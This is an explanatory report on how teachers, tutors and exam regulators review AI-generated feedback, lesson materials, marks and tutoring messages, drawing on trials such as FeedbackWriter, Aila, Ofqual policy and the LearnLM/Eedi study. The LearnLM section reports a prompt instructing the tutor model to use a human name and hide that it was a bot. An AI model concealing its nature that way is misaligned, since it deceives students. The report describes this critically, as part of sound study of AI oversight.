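Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested AI suggestions in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The teaching assistants commented on essays in a program called FeedbackWriter. For each criterion in the marking guide, the program highlights the relevant sentences, labels the criterion as met or missing, and offers both a suggested comment and a stock comment from earlier semesters. The box for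 the final comment starts empty, so students receive only what the teaching assistant enters.

The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, each with their own group of students, to work with or without the AI suggestions on the first essay. The assistants switched conditions for the second essay. Those without AI had the same criteria and stock comments as those with it. Students received comments on a first draft, revised it, and could take a short test the day after the final deadline.

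Average essay scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final one with AI suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for differences such as the quality of the first draft, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage of AI suggestions at 5 percentage points. They described this as a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d of 0.50), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. Test scores did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the better essays are not clear evidence that students learned more.

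Another reason for caution about the essay scores is that they came from the same AI process that produced the suggestions, so students may partly have learned to satisfy the criteria as the software applies them. Lu and colleagues had an expert check 60 essays, and the software's labels matched the expert's 84.6% of the time. The trial is good evidence that assistants with AI helped students revise more than assistants without it. But it had no group that received unchecked AI comments, so it cannot separate the value of the checking from that of the AI drafts.

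### When the assistants accepted, edited or dismissed suggestions

The assistants inserted 3,141 AI comments, about half of all the comments they gave, and 1,348 stock comments. They edited 806 of these. In interviews, they praised the AI comments for being specific and for asking guiding questions without giving away the answer, which they found hard to do themselves. They trusted the stock comments more because the instructor had already approved them.

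Assistants edited comments that were too vague to help. One student called two goods "substitutes" when the criterion required "substitutes in consumption", so an assistant added a question asking what kind of substitutes they were. Assistants also cut praise and explanation that they thought busy students would skip. When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants replaced several narrow comments with one broader comment.

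The assistants focused on correcting the software's "met" and "missing" labels, which affected students' scores. They overturned 11.3% of these labels but corrected the highlighting, which only helped them find the right passage, 11 times in the whole trial.

The expert's check gives a rough upper limit on the share of wrong labels the assistants caught. If 15.4% of the labels were wrong and the assistants overturned 11.3%, they corrected at most 73% of the wrong ones, even if every change they made was right. This limit is approximate because it relies on one expert and 60 essays that may not be typical of those the assistants saw. It is still more informative than the 88.7% acceptance rate alone.

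The errors the assistants missed were probably the lenient ones. The assistants said the software tended to be too strict, and they found it easy to correct a "missing" label when the student had met the criterion. A wrong "met" label was harder to notice because it gave them no reason to look again. One assistant said that in such a case "I might skip over something."

Some errors came from vague criteria in the prompt. One criterion originally required "a thorough welfare analysis". The assistants knew from the course that this meant discussing several kinds of gain and loss, but a model without that information might accept an essay that covered only one. The researchers and instructors rewrote such criteria to specify what students had to include.

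Assistants overturned an average of 4.7 labels per first draft on the first essay and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to clearer criteria, but a different group of assistants received the AI suggestions for the second essay, and less careful checking would also have reduced the number. To rule out less careful checking, the researchers would need to know what share of the wrong labels assistants caught on each essay.

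### Teachers correcting ChatGPT's word problems

Reviewers need a different kind of knowledge to check lesson materials. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026) watched seven US maths teachers use ChatGPT to rewrite textbook problems around the interests of their 12- and 13-year-old students. The teachers produced 143 problems, each taking about four prompts and four minutes.

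After their opening requests, the teachers sent 415 more prompts. Many only swapped one snack or celebrity for another, but some corrected faults. The researchers classed 92 prompts as fixing unrealistic numbers or quantities, such as half a coin, and 64 as fixing an unrealistic setting, such as children shopping for curtain rods. Another 27 dealt with readability and 16 with the difficulty or clarity of the maths. Fewer than ten concerned inappropriate or biased content, including one about a problem that tracked a person's weight.

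A general check for mathematical accuracy could miss many of these faults. When ChatGPT changed a problem about a plane into one about a car, the maths was still correct, but the car was going faster than the speed limit. The teacher noticed because they knew how fast cars go. Walkington and colleagues suggest that teachers may be less critical when they know little about a student's interest, since ChatGPT may seem to know more than they do. For example, one student pointed out that headphones on TikTok Shop usually cost less than a problem stated, which a teacher who has never used TikTok Shop may not realise.

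The teachers had two hours of training, and researchers watched them work and asked for their reasons, so they were probably more careful than they would have been working alone. Even so, Walkington and colleagues conclude that involving a teacher does not guarantee that the teacher will check the material, or that any checking will be effective.

In a follow-up study, *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026) added four AI checkers. These examined each problem for mathematical consistency, realism, reading level and relevance to students, and another AI agent revised any problem that failed. Eight teachers then reviewed the results and accepted 166 of 212 problems (78%) without changes. This was almost the same as the acceptance rate on Tutoria, but in the follow-up the software had already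 fixed many faults before the teachers' review.

Some faults remained. One teacher found that a problem about circles had become a general proportion problem with no circles. The researchers saw no teacher identify a mathematical error in a final version, but 18 student comments described the maths as unclear. One student could not tell whether a quantity was positive or negative. Some of these students may have found the maths itself hard, but a teacher who already knows a problem's intended meaning can easily miss an ambiguity that confuses a student.

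### How many errors AI lesson materials contain

The available measurements come from small samples and cover very different faults. In *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026), 24 teachers made pictures for maths lessons using three methods of controlling the AI. With one method, 70 of 117 pictures (60%) showed the right number of objects. The teachers thought the best way to keep the numbers right was a method that let them adjust a picture after the AI had made it.

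Other faults in AI-written lessons are harder to see. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) found that the learning objectives in 15 high-school physics plans emphasised recall and basic comprehension. *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025) gave AI-written lessons consistently low scores for the authenticity of their references.

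A teacher can count the apples in a picture in seconds, but has to search for a reference to check that it exists. A physics plan that asks students only to remember things may contain no false statements, so the teacher has to notice what is missing. A teacher who reads the picture, the reference and the plan with equal care will therefore catch some faults much more often than others. Error rates will change as models improve, so a school should not assume that 40% of the pictures it generates today will be wrong.

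### How Aila builds in teacher review

Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson resources for schools, designed its AI lesson assistant, Aila, around teacher review. According to Oak's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, the teacher agrees each section in turn and can edit all the resources at the end. Oak deliberately chose not to have Aila generate a whole lesson at once.

*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes three further safeguards. Oak National Academy gives the model detailed instructions on suitable content, and a filter blocks attempts to manipulate the model. A separate AI moderator then reads each section without seeing the teacher's request. The moderator adds guidance to sensitive material and blocks lessons that it classes as harmful. Oak also considers Aila unsuitable for topics that need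 complete accuracy, such as first aid and specific laws.

The moderator checks for harmful or sensitive content, so the teacher still has to find ordinary factual errors, such as the wrong date for a battle in a history quiz. Clark and colleagues expect teachers to review material before and after they download it. Approving a lesson in sections gives a teacher several chances to catch a mistake, but a teacher in a hurry can click through all ten sections without reading them.

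The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend...?* describes a randomised trial with teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds in 86 schools in autumn 2025. Teachers with access to Aila spent less time preparing lessons, and independent teachers judged their resources to be no worse than the comparison group's. Many teachers had adapted Aila's material before using it. The result is reassuring about what reached the classroom, although teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons. It does not show how many errors the drafts contained or how many the teachers removed.

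The benefits were greatest for teachers who were new to the profession or less confident in their subject knowledge, but these teachers may also be the least able to check the output. Writing for Oak, Urquhart (2026) warns in *Choosing AI for your school?* that errors might go unnoticed, particularly by non-specialists and teachers early in their careers. For example, a teacher who uses Aila because they have never taught electric circuits may not notice an error in the worksheet, such as the claim that a bulb uses up the current.

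## Marks and grades suggested by AI

Teachers can often spot an error in an AI-drafted comment by reading it. A suggested mark is harder to check, because a teacher cannot tell from the number 14 alone that it should have been 16. To find out, the teacher has to read the student's work, apply the mark scheme and decide on a mark, which is the work the AI was meant to reduce.

### How a language model arrives at a mark

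Marking software is older than chatbots. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, describes several kinds. The simplest is a scoring engine that, for example, gives a mark for "oxygen" or any misspelling that examiners have chosen to accept, and no mark for any other answer. Other systems learn from answers that people have already marked. They measure features of the text, such as its length or vocabulary, and find the combination that best predicts the examiners' marks.

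A general-purpose language model can mark without that training. A teacher puts the mark scheme and the student's answer into a prompt, and the model generates a mark the way it generates any other text, by predicting what comes next. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, used this method to mark short answers at a US university. Their prompts had five parts:

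- a brief instruction to grade the answer
- the full question
- the instructor's rubric, explaining what separates strong answers from weak ones
- about ten students' answers, chosen at random, with the instructor's marks and comments
- the new answer

The ten examples matter because a rubric rarely specifies how strictly to mark. If the rubric allows two marks for explaining a cause, and the instructor gives both for one well-chosen phrase in the examples, the model will probably do the same.

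A model's comment on an answer may not show how it produced the mark. Williamson warns that explanations of AI marks can be misleading, and that a model's confidence in a mark does not necessarily match its accuracy. An exam board would also find it hard to prove that a mark was based on the whole answer and not just the first half.

Handwriting adds another source of error. Most exam answers in England are on paper, so software has to transcribe them before a model can mark them. Transcription tools built on language models sometimes replace an unusual word with a common one or "correct" what looks like a mistake. This could remove a student's spelling error, or an unusual but correct term, before the marking starts.

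### Ways of dividing the work between people and AI

Williamson's paper covers arrangements that range from AI marking alone to AI that only checks people's marks. The main ones are:

| Arrangement | What people do | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the sole marker | Nothing before students get their results | It breaks Ofqual's rules |
| AI marks and a person checks a sample | Re-mark some of the scripts | An error in the sample casts doubt on the rest |
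| AI marks and a person reviews every mark | Approve or change each mark | Anchoring, careless approval and little time saved |
| AI is a second marker or quality check | Mark every script, then look again where the AI disagrees | Someone has to decide which mark is better |
| AI marks most scripts and a person marks the difficult ones | Mark the scripts that the software flags | Students may face slightly different standards |
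| AI and a person mark different criteria | Mark the criteria that need more judgement | Both may reward the same point |
| AI supports marker training | Get more training if their marks differ from the AI's | The AI's mark may be the wrong one |

The effect of an AI second marker on a student's result depends on how the exam board uses the AI's mark. Suppose an examiner gives an essay 15 out of 20 and the AI gives it 9. If the board averages the two, the student gets 12, which may not reflect the essay's quality, whichever marker was right. If the board uses the AI as a quality check, it sends the essay to a second examiner because of the six-mark gap, and the AI's mark doesn't count towards the result.

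Checking only a sample takes less time, but it is hard to decide what to do if the sample contains errors. If a college re-marks 50 of 500 scripts and finds five serious errors, it should expect about 45 more among the 450 that nobody has read. Williamson asks whether people would then have to re-mark everything. Re-marking only the scripts that seem affected would be quicker, but the college would need to know why the errors happened, and with a language model it may never find out.

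### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

In September 2023 Ofqual told every awarding organisation it regulates that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual's policy paper on AI explains that the regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency about how the AI awards marks (Ofqual, 2024).

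Better technology could address the second reason but not the first. Even a model that never made a mistake would not be a person, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before an exam board could rely on it alone. The rules still allow simple computer marking, such as for multiple-choice papers, because Ofqual does not count software as AI if experts set the marking rules and the software cannot adapt them.

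Ofqual's blog post *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Students can challenge an exam mark and have it reviewed, but the post warns that this is difficult if nobody can reliably explain why the AI awarded the mark. Ofqual is more hopeful about using AI to train markers and check the quality of their work.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 and plans to enable safe innovation while continuing to manage the risks. It describes its approach as unchanged in a notice that the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

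The rule against using AI as the sole marker also applies outside national exams. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023) states that it covers work marked by colleges and training providers, including assessments they have designed. It also covers internal quality assurance, in which one member of staff checks another's assessment decisions. Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks or reviews marking. A tutor therefore cannot leave a chatbot to decide whether a learner's portfolio meets the criteria for a unit, and the provider cannot leave the checking of such decisions to another chatbot.

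How much the person has to do is less clear. Williamson writes that AI may not be the "sole or primary" marker, which would rule out AI marking with a person checking a sample. But she also leaves open how much human involvement is enough for accountability. If a tutor approves thirty AI marks without opening the work, the AI is in practice the sole marker, even though the records will show thirty human approvals.

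The rule also applies only to regulated qualifications, so it does not cover weekly quizzes, mock exams or university essays. Universities may face resistance from students, who tend to be "vehemently opposed" to academics using AI in marking, according to Wonkhe.

### How accurate AI marks are

Accuracy is easy to define when an answer is either right or wrong. For an essay, several marks may be defensible, so researchers usually measure how closely the AI agrees with experienced examiners. The simplest measure is the percentage of marks that match. Another, quadratic weighted kappa, adjusts for matches that would happen by chance and gives more weight to large disagreements, so that a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

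High agreement with examiners does not prove that a system rewards the right things. If good essays in a subject tend to be long, software could match examiners fairly well by counting words, until students discovered that padding earned marks. Williamson therefore argues that agreement with people is not enough evidence for using AI in high-stakes marking. She also finds no general case for this use in current research, and wants evidence for each qualification, type of question and group of candidates.

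How accurate AI marking appears depends on the measure. In the recent FeedbackWriter trial, the software's labels matched an expert's about 85% of the time. At that rate, if an essay has ten criteria and errors occur independently, the software would get all ten labels right for fewer than one essay in five. Some errors would cancel out in the total mark, so an essay could receive the correct total but wrong advice about what to improve.

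Heinrich and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI marking in 2023 and 2024, using GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Their main analysis covers 3,080 answers from 271 students in four classes. For each question, instructors marked about ten randomly chosen answers and the AI marked the rest, 88% of the total. Students received the AI's marks and could ask for a person to regrade any answer.

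The researchers first tested whether students who did well on other questions also got higher marks on the question being marked. Overall, this relationship was about as strong for AI marks as for instructors' marks, though it was weaker with AI in two classes and stronger in one. Students asked for a regrade of only 1.4% of answers, and slightly more often when a person had marked the answer. Only one request exposed an important mistake, which involved an instructor copying the AI's output into the wrong place.

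These results are encouraging for low-stakes tests, but none of them directly measures how often the AI gave a wrong mark. Regrade requests miss errors in students' favour, since no student asked for fewer marks. Students also knew that a regrade could lower their mark, which would have discouraged some from reporting small errors. Measuring accuracy would have required instructors to mark the AI's share of the answers too, without seeing its marks.

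The e-Assessment Association, the trade body for digital assessment, cites a higher figure. Its article *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent answers to a person when its confidence was low. The association does not name the project or explain how close two marks had to be to count as agreeing. At 91% agreement, 30,000 responses would include about 2,700 disagreements, and a person would review those only if the system's confidence in them was low.

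### Bias between groups of students

An AI marker can be too strict without being biased between groups. If it gives every student one mark less than an examiner would, an exam board can correct this by adding one mark to every score. If it gives first-language English speakers one mark less and everyone else two marks less, it is biased against the second group by one mark.

Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang (2024), whose method Williamson describes as useful, look for bias in two steps. They calculate the average difference between AI and human marks for each group, then compare students whose work is of similar quality. Without the second step, an AI that marked all weak essays lower than humans did would seem biased against any group that had written more of them. When they had GPT-4o score about 13,000 US school essays on a six-point scale, its scores averaged roughly 0.9 points below the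 human ones. For Asian American and Pacific Islander students, the difference was about 1.1 points.

A later study of the same model suggests how one kind of bias might arise. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?*, used a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays. GPT-4o could to some extent infer from an essay whether English was the writer's first language. It made larger scoring errors for non-native speakers when it correctly identified them as non-native.

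Removing names from scripts would not prevent this, because the writing itself can suggest that a student is a non-native speaker. The finding does not prove that the model marks students down for being non-native speakers, since the essays that are easiest to identify may also contain the most language errors, which may affect the score directly. Newer models may behave differently, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to a tool that a school buys today. The school would have to repeat the comparison with that tool and its own students.

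People's marks can also be biased, which complicates comparing them with AI's. Software trained on human marks can copy the markers' prejudices. Williamson notes that a general-purpose model working only from a mark scheme avoids this problem, but may have picked up other biases from the text it was trained on.

### How a teacher found a scoring error in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses AI to score essays in its state tests, the MCAS. The software works from examples that people have scored, and people also read about 10% of the essays it marks. This arrangement failed for roughly 1,400 essays in 2025, the broadcaster NBC10 Boston reported that year.

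The error was discovered after the state sent preliminary results to school districts in the summer. A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell was reading essays by her third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, and noticed that some of the scores made no sense. She told her principal, who told the district. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, then read about 1,000 essays. She found one with a score of zero that she thought deserved six points out of seven, and others that had lost a point because the pupil had not put quotation marks around words from the reading passage.

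The district reported the problem to the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays. The state blamed a temporary technical issue and corrected the results in August.

The teacher had the essay next to the score, knew what her pupils could do, and had time to read it before the results became final. A random tenth of the affected essays would have been about 140, enough to reveal a pattern if the second readers had compared their scores with the AI's in time. The case is less reassuring about small errors, because a teacher can easily spot a zero on a good essay but has little reason to question a four that should have been a five.

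### What Greek teachers did with a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece corrected a wrong mark. Each teacher saw one student exercise in a subject close to their own, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and then marked it.

The suggested mark was always 5, and it was always wrong. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In the "harsh" version, four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the "lenient" version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI grading system. No AI had produced it, so any difference between the two groups came from the label.

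The researchers measured each teacher's error with what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A teacher who raises the harsh 5 to 6.5 has a gap of |6.5 − 8| = 1.5. A teacher who leaves it at 5 has a gap of 3, and one who gives 8 has a gap of 0. In the lenient version, a teacher who lowers the 5 to 4 has a gap of |4 − 2| = 2.

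| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (harsh) | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| 5 (lenient) | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from AI. The difference before adjustment was 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for characteristics such as teachers' subject, county, age and usual strictness, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.3 points, which gives their headline figure of 22%. The adjusted estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.5, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

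For lenient marks, the researchers detected no difference between the labels. This does not show that the label made no difference, because the confidence interval, from −0.63 to 0.41, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

The size of the gaps under both labels matters more than the label itself. A wrong mark from a colleague also left teachers 1.4 or 1.9 points from the fair mark on average, where keeping the suggested 5 would have left them 3 points away. They had a list of right and wrong answers, and each correct answer was worth two points, so a total of 5 was impossible without half marks. Goulas and colleagues interpret the results as strong anchoring on the suggestion, whoever supplied it. If they are right, replacing the AI with a human first marker would remove only a small part of the problem.

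The experiment cannot show exactly how strong the anchoring was, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Some teachers might have given the weak student more than 2 anyway, out of kindness or to reward effort. The averages also don't show how many teachers caught the error. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers changed nothing and half corrected the mark completely, or that everyone corrected it halfway.

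#### Which teachers deferred to the AI label

For harsh marks, the effect of the AI label was statistically significant among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49). It was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those who rated their skills lower. No group showed a significant effect for lenient marks.

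Choosing reviewers on this basis would be unwise, because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences between them. The results are still evidence against the assumption that teachers who are comfortable with technology will be better at spotting its errors.

Scepticism about AI did not stop the teachers from being influenced by its harsh marks either. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. In written comments, several said that an AI would lack information about a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. Teachers who sincerely object to AI marking in principle may still leave too much of an AI's harsh mark in place.

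The paper attributes the effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. In its statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. But teachers rated ability and responsibility after giving their mark, so they may have been justifying it. The paper also reports that teachers on average rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with their deferring to its competence.

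#### How far the results apply

Marking real work is harder than the task in the experiment, where teachers did not have to work out which answers were correct and the whole survey took a median of 7.2 minutes. A teacher with many ambiguous essays to mark might rely more on a suggested mark, or might ignore it and form an independent view. The teachers in the experiment also saw only one exercise, so they had no chance to learn that the marker was unreliable.

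The sample excluded vocational, evening and special schools, so the results are weak evidence of how assessors at training providers would behave. The sample also came from one country and had a higher share of older and highly educated teachers than the profession as a whole.

### Should the teacher or the AI mark first?

All the Greek teachers saw the suggested mark before they gave their own. Teachers could instead mark before seeing the suggestion. Williamson lists anchoring as one of the risks when a person reviews the AI's marks, and says that having people and AI mark separately avoids it. This is a reasonable inference from what psychologists know about anchoring, but she does not test it in her paper.

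A small experiment in another profession did compare the two orders. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays and saw an AI tool's findings either from the start or only after recording their own. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

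If teachers behave the same way, marking before they see the AI's mark would protect them from its errors but also make them slower to accept its corrections of their own. A teacher who has already given 11 may dismiss an AI's 14 even when 14 is the better mark. It may therefore help to have someone else settle large disagreements. Given the effect of the AI label in Greece, that person should probably see both marks without being told which came from the AI.

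Having teachers mark work before they see the AI's suggestion also works only if the first mark counts. If the software lets them overwrite it afterwards, they may still anchor on the AI's mark. Experts in the EduPanel study rated teaching videos before they saw the AI's ratings, and they still changed some of their own when the AI was wrong. Keeping both the first and final marks would at least let a college see how often teachers changed them and in which direction.

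Marking before seeing the AI's mark takes longer, because a teacher who sees the AI's mark first can skim the essay. The radiologists took no longer when they went first, but they had to examine the X-ray either way. If marking an essay properly takes eight minutes and skimming it takes three, a teacher with thirty essays would spend four hours marking them first, or an hour and a half approving the AI's marks. Most of the time saved comes from not reading the essays closely, so a school cannot have the full saving if it wants an independent check on every essay.

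Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a follow-up that would fill one of the gaps in their first experiment. They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and randomly assign them to see no suggested mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI's marks would be wrong. The group without a suggestion would let researchers measure how much an AI mark changes the marks teachers give, and the third group would show whether a reason helps teachers reject wrong marks or makes those marks more persuasive. The design does not include teachers who mark first and see the AI's mark afterwards, so it would not show whether the order matters.

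### Are AI marks more consistent than tired teachers' marks?

Supporters of AI marking rightly object to comparing it with a perfect human marker. The e-Assessment Association says that fatigue, inconsistency and gradual drift in examiners' standards are well-known problems. Exam boards train markers and monitor their marks to limit these problems, but they do not have the time or money to double-mark every script. Heinrich and colleagues add that human markers may work from unstated criteria and let their impression of a student affect the mark. An AI does not get tired, and it need not know who wrote the essay.

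The argument for testing AI marking is good, but it assumes that the AI is consistent. Heinrich and colleagues write that an instructor can run the same prompt on the same answer again and reproduce the result. Williamson points out that generative AI may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Older scoring systems give identical results each time. A school can check a language model's consistency by submitting the same thirty scripts twice, and should repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model.

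Consistency is also valuable only if the marks are fair. A tired teacher's errors are partly random, and random errors tend to cancel out when several people mark a student's work. Suppose six teachers each mark one of a student's essays, and their errors are independent with a typical size (standard deviation) of three marks. The typical error in the student's average is then 3/√6, or about 1.2 marks. If one AI marks all six essays and consistently takes three marks from students who write in a certain style, such a student's average is still three marks too low.

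The AI's error in this example would also affect every similar student in the school, or in the country if an exam board used the same system. But a consistent error is easier to correct once someone has found it, because the board can identify the affected students and adjust their marks. If one examiner marked badly for an evening, the effects would be much harder to trace.

Heinrich and colleagues acknowledge that their trial did not test whether AI avoids the effects of fatigue. To test this directly, researchers could place copies of the same scripts early and late in a marker's pile, have the AI mark those scripts several times, and compare how much the marker's and the AI's marks varied. They would also need an expert panel's marks for the scripts, or they might rate the AI highly for making the same mistake every time.

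Exam boards could use AI to look for fatigue in human markers. If an examiner's marks match the AI's in the first fifty scripts but average two marks below the AI's in the last fifty, a senior examiner has good reason to re-mark some of the later ones. The later scripts might be weaker in ways the AI has missed, so the senior examiner should read them before seeing either mark.

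## AI tutors and chatbots that talk with students directly

Staff usually check an AI tutor's messages after the student has read them, through logs, reports or alerts, because students expect a reply within seconds.

### Why a conversation is hard to check

Chats are hard to review for reasons besides their speed. A reviewer can judge a worksheet on its own, but the reply "Yes, exactly" is right or wrong depending on what the student has just typed, so the reviewer has to read back through the chat. Some faults also build up over several messages. Answering a question with another question may be sensible each time and still exasperate the student by the eighth. Students can also change the subject, so a chat about equations may turn into one about a fight at home.

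| | Review before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|
| Student's experience | Waits while a person approves each reply | Gets each reply at once |
| A wrong reply | The reviewer can stop it | The student has already read it |
| A pattern over several weeks | Hard to see from single messages | Logs and reports can reveal it |
| A student in distress | A person is already reading | A person reads only after an alert, or by chance |
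| Staff needed | Someone on duty for every few chats | Someone to read alerts and samples |

### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

Google and Eedi, a maths platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use, tested the first arrangement in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, published in December 2025. The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matched a known misconception. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help.

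Ninety-one of the students received a pre-written hint. The other 74 entered a text chat, where the platform randomly assigned a human tutor either to run the chat alone or to supervise LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. In supervised chats, the model drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and worked in both kinds of chat, which looked the same on the student's screen.

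| Help the student received | Corrected the mistake on a second try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a hint at helping students correct a mistake. The difference between the two is less certain. On the next topic, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead. Given the data and their assumptions, the researchers estimated a 95% chance that the true difference was between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), which includes no difference and a small disadvantage. They put the probability that LearnLM did better at 93.6%.

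Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, but that interval does not support so strong a claim. Eedi's later post, *Launched*, more cautiously calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions". The outcome was also narrow, based on a single question that the student answered on the same day as the chat.

### What the tutors changed

The tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without edits. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44.3%). Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or fitted it better to the question, and 19.5% adjusted its tone.

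Tutors made most of the edits for pace because LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had understood. It had been instructed to guide students towards the answer without giving it away. In one case, a student chose the right option and LearnLM drafted a message asking them to explain why it was correct. The tutor instead confirmed the answer and gave the reason. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem, and one said that students "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question.

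Edits for tone included removing emojis that seemed fake and adding a personal touch for a student the tutor had helped before. LearnLM could not add that personal touch because it had no record of earlier chats.

The tutors noticed these problems because they were following the conversation. A teacher who read the log a day later might find every question reasonable and miss that the student had wanted to leave four messages earlier. The acceptance rate also looks less impressive across a whole chat. A typical supervised chat had about eight turns, so if each turn had one draft and the edits fell at random, a tutor would have changed something in about ten chats out of eleven.

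### Did anyone look for errors that the tutors missed?

After the trial, tutors compared the drafts that had been changed with the versions students received, and flagged anything false or harmful. They found five factual errors, 0.1% of all the drafts, and nothing harmful. The researchers describe no such review of the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved.

The five known errors are all in drafts that a tutor had edited. If a tutor approved a false statement by mistake, the audit would not have found it. The 0.1% error rate is therefore a minimum, and the trial cannot show what share of errors tutors caught. Five errors in 926 edited drafts is about 0.5%. If the approved drafts contained errors at the same rate, about 15 false messages would have reached students. Nobody has counted them, and the true number may well be lower because tutors were trying to remove errors.

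Three of the five errors were about the conversation, not the maths. In one, the draft told a student that they had chosen "Certain" when they had chosen "Impossible". Someone who read only the draft would have seen nothing wrong with it. Anyone auditing the approved messages would therefore need to see the question and the student's answers, and ideally would not have approved the messages themselves.

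### What the trial cannot show about AI on its own

As in the FeedbackWriter trial, no group of students received unchecked AI messages, so the results cannot show what the tutors' approval added. The tutors' edits may have kept many students from giving up, or students might have learned just as much from the unedited drafts, in which case the school would be paying for checks that did little for learning.

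The model's prompt is another reason not to apply the result to AI working alone. It included a human name for LearnLM, an instruction not to let students know it was a bot, and example replies to rudeness, such as "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" A qualified teacher approved each message, so this claim was partly true, and the researchers had told students that tutors might use AI. Without the teacher, the claim would deceive students.

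A second trial has the same gap. In Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), human tutors supervise the AI's messages in both AI groups. One group's AI has access only to the current question and mistake, while the other's also has the student's history. The remaining students get either standard materials or a human tutor. Eedi reports 1,525 students in ten schools, and the trial uses a standardised maths test and questionnaires on motivation and confidence. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), which probably covers this trial, reports that Eedi's AI tutor matched human tutors in live help but did not improve standardised test scores. A student's success on the next question may therefore be a poor guide to lasting progress.

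### How many chats one tutor can supervise

Approving each message takes a lot of tutors' time, even when the drafts are good. Because tutors in the first trial switched between the two kinds of chat, the researchers ran a separate simulation to estimate how many chats a tutor could handle. Six tutors pretended to be students and opened a new chat every minute until the tutor on duty pressed a help button or left a chat idle for more than a minute.

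Tutors supervising LearnLM managed an average of 3.5 chats at once, compared with 2.3 for tutors working alone. But supervised chats took longer, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9, so the number of chats per hour rose only from about 35 to 41. The estimated cost of a chat, nearly all of it the tutor's pay, fell from £1.00 to 86p.

If each tutor handled 3.5 chats at once, a class of thirty students all chatting at the same time would need nine tutors. Eedi needs fewer because a chat starts only when a student makes a mistake and ends when the mistake is resolved. Tutors could no longer cope at 3.5 chats, so a sensible workload would be lower. A school could afford this staffing for short, targeted sessions, but hardly for a chatbot that every student can use for homework.

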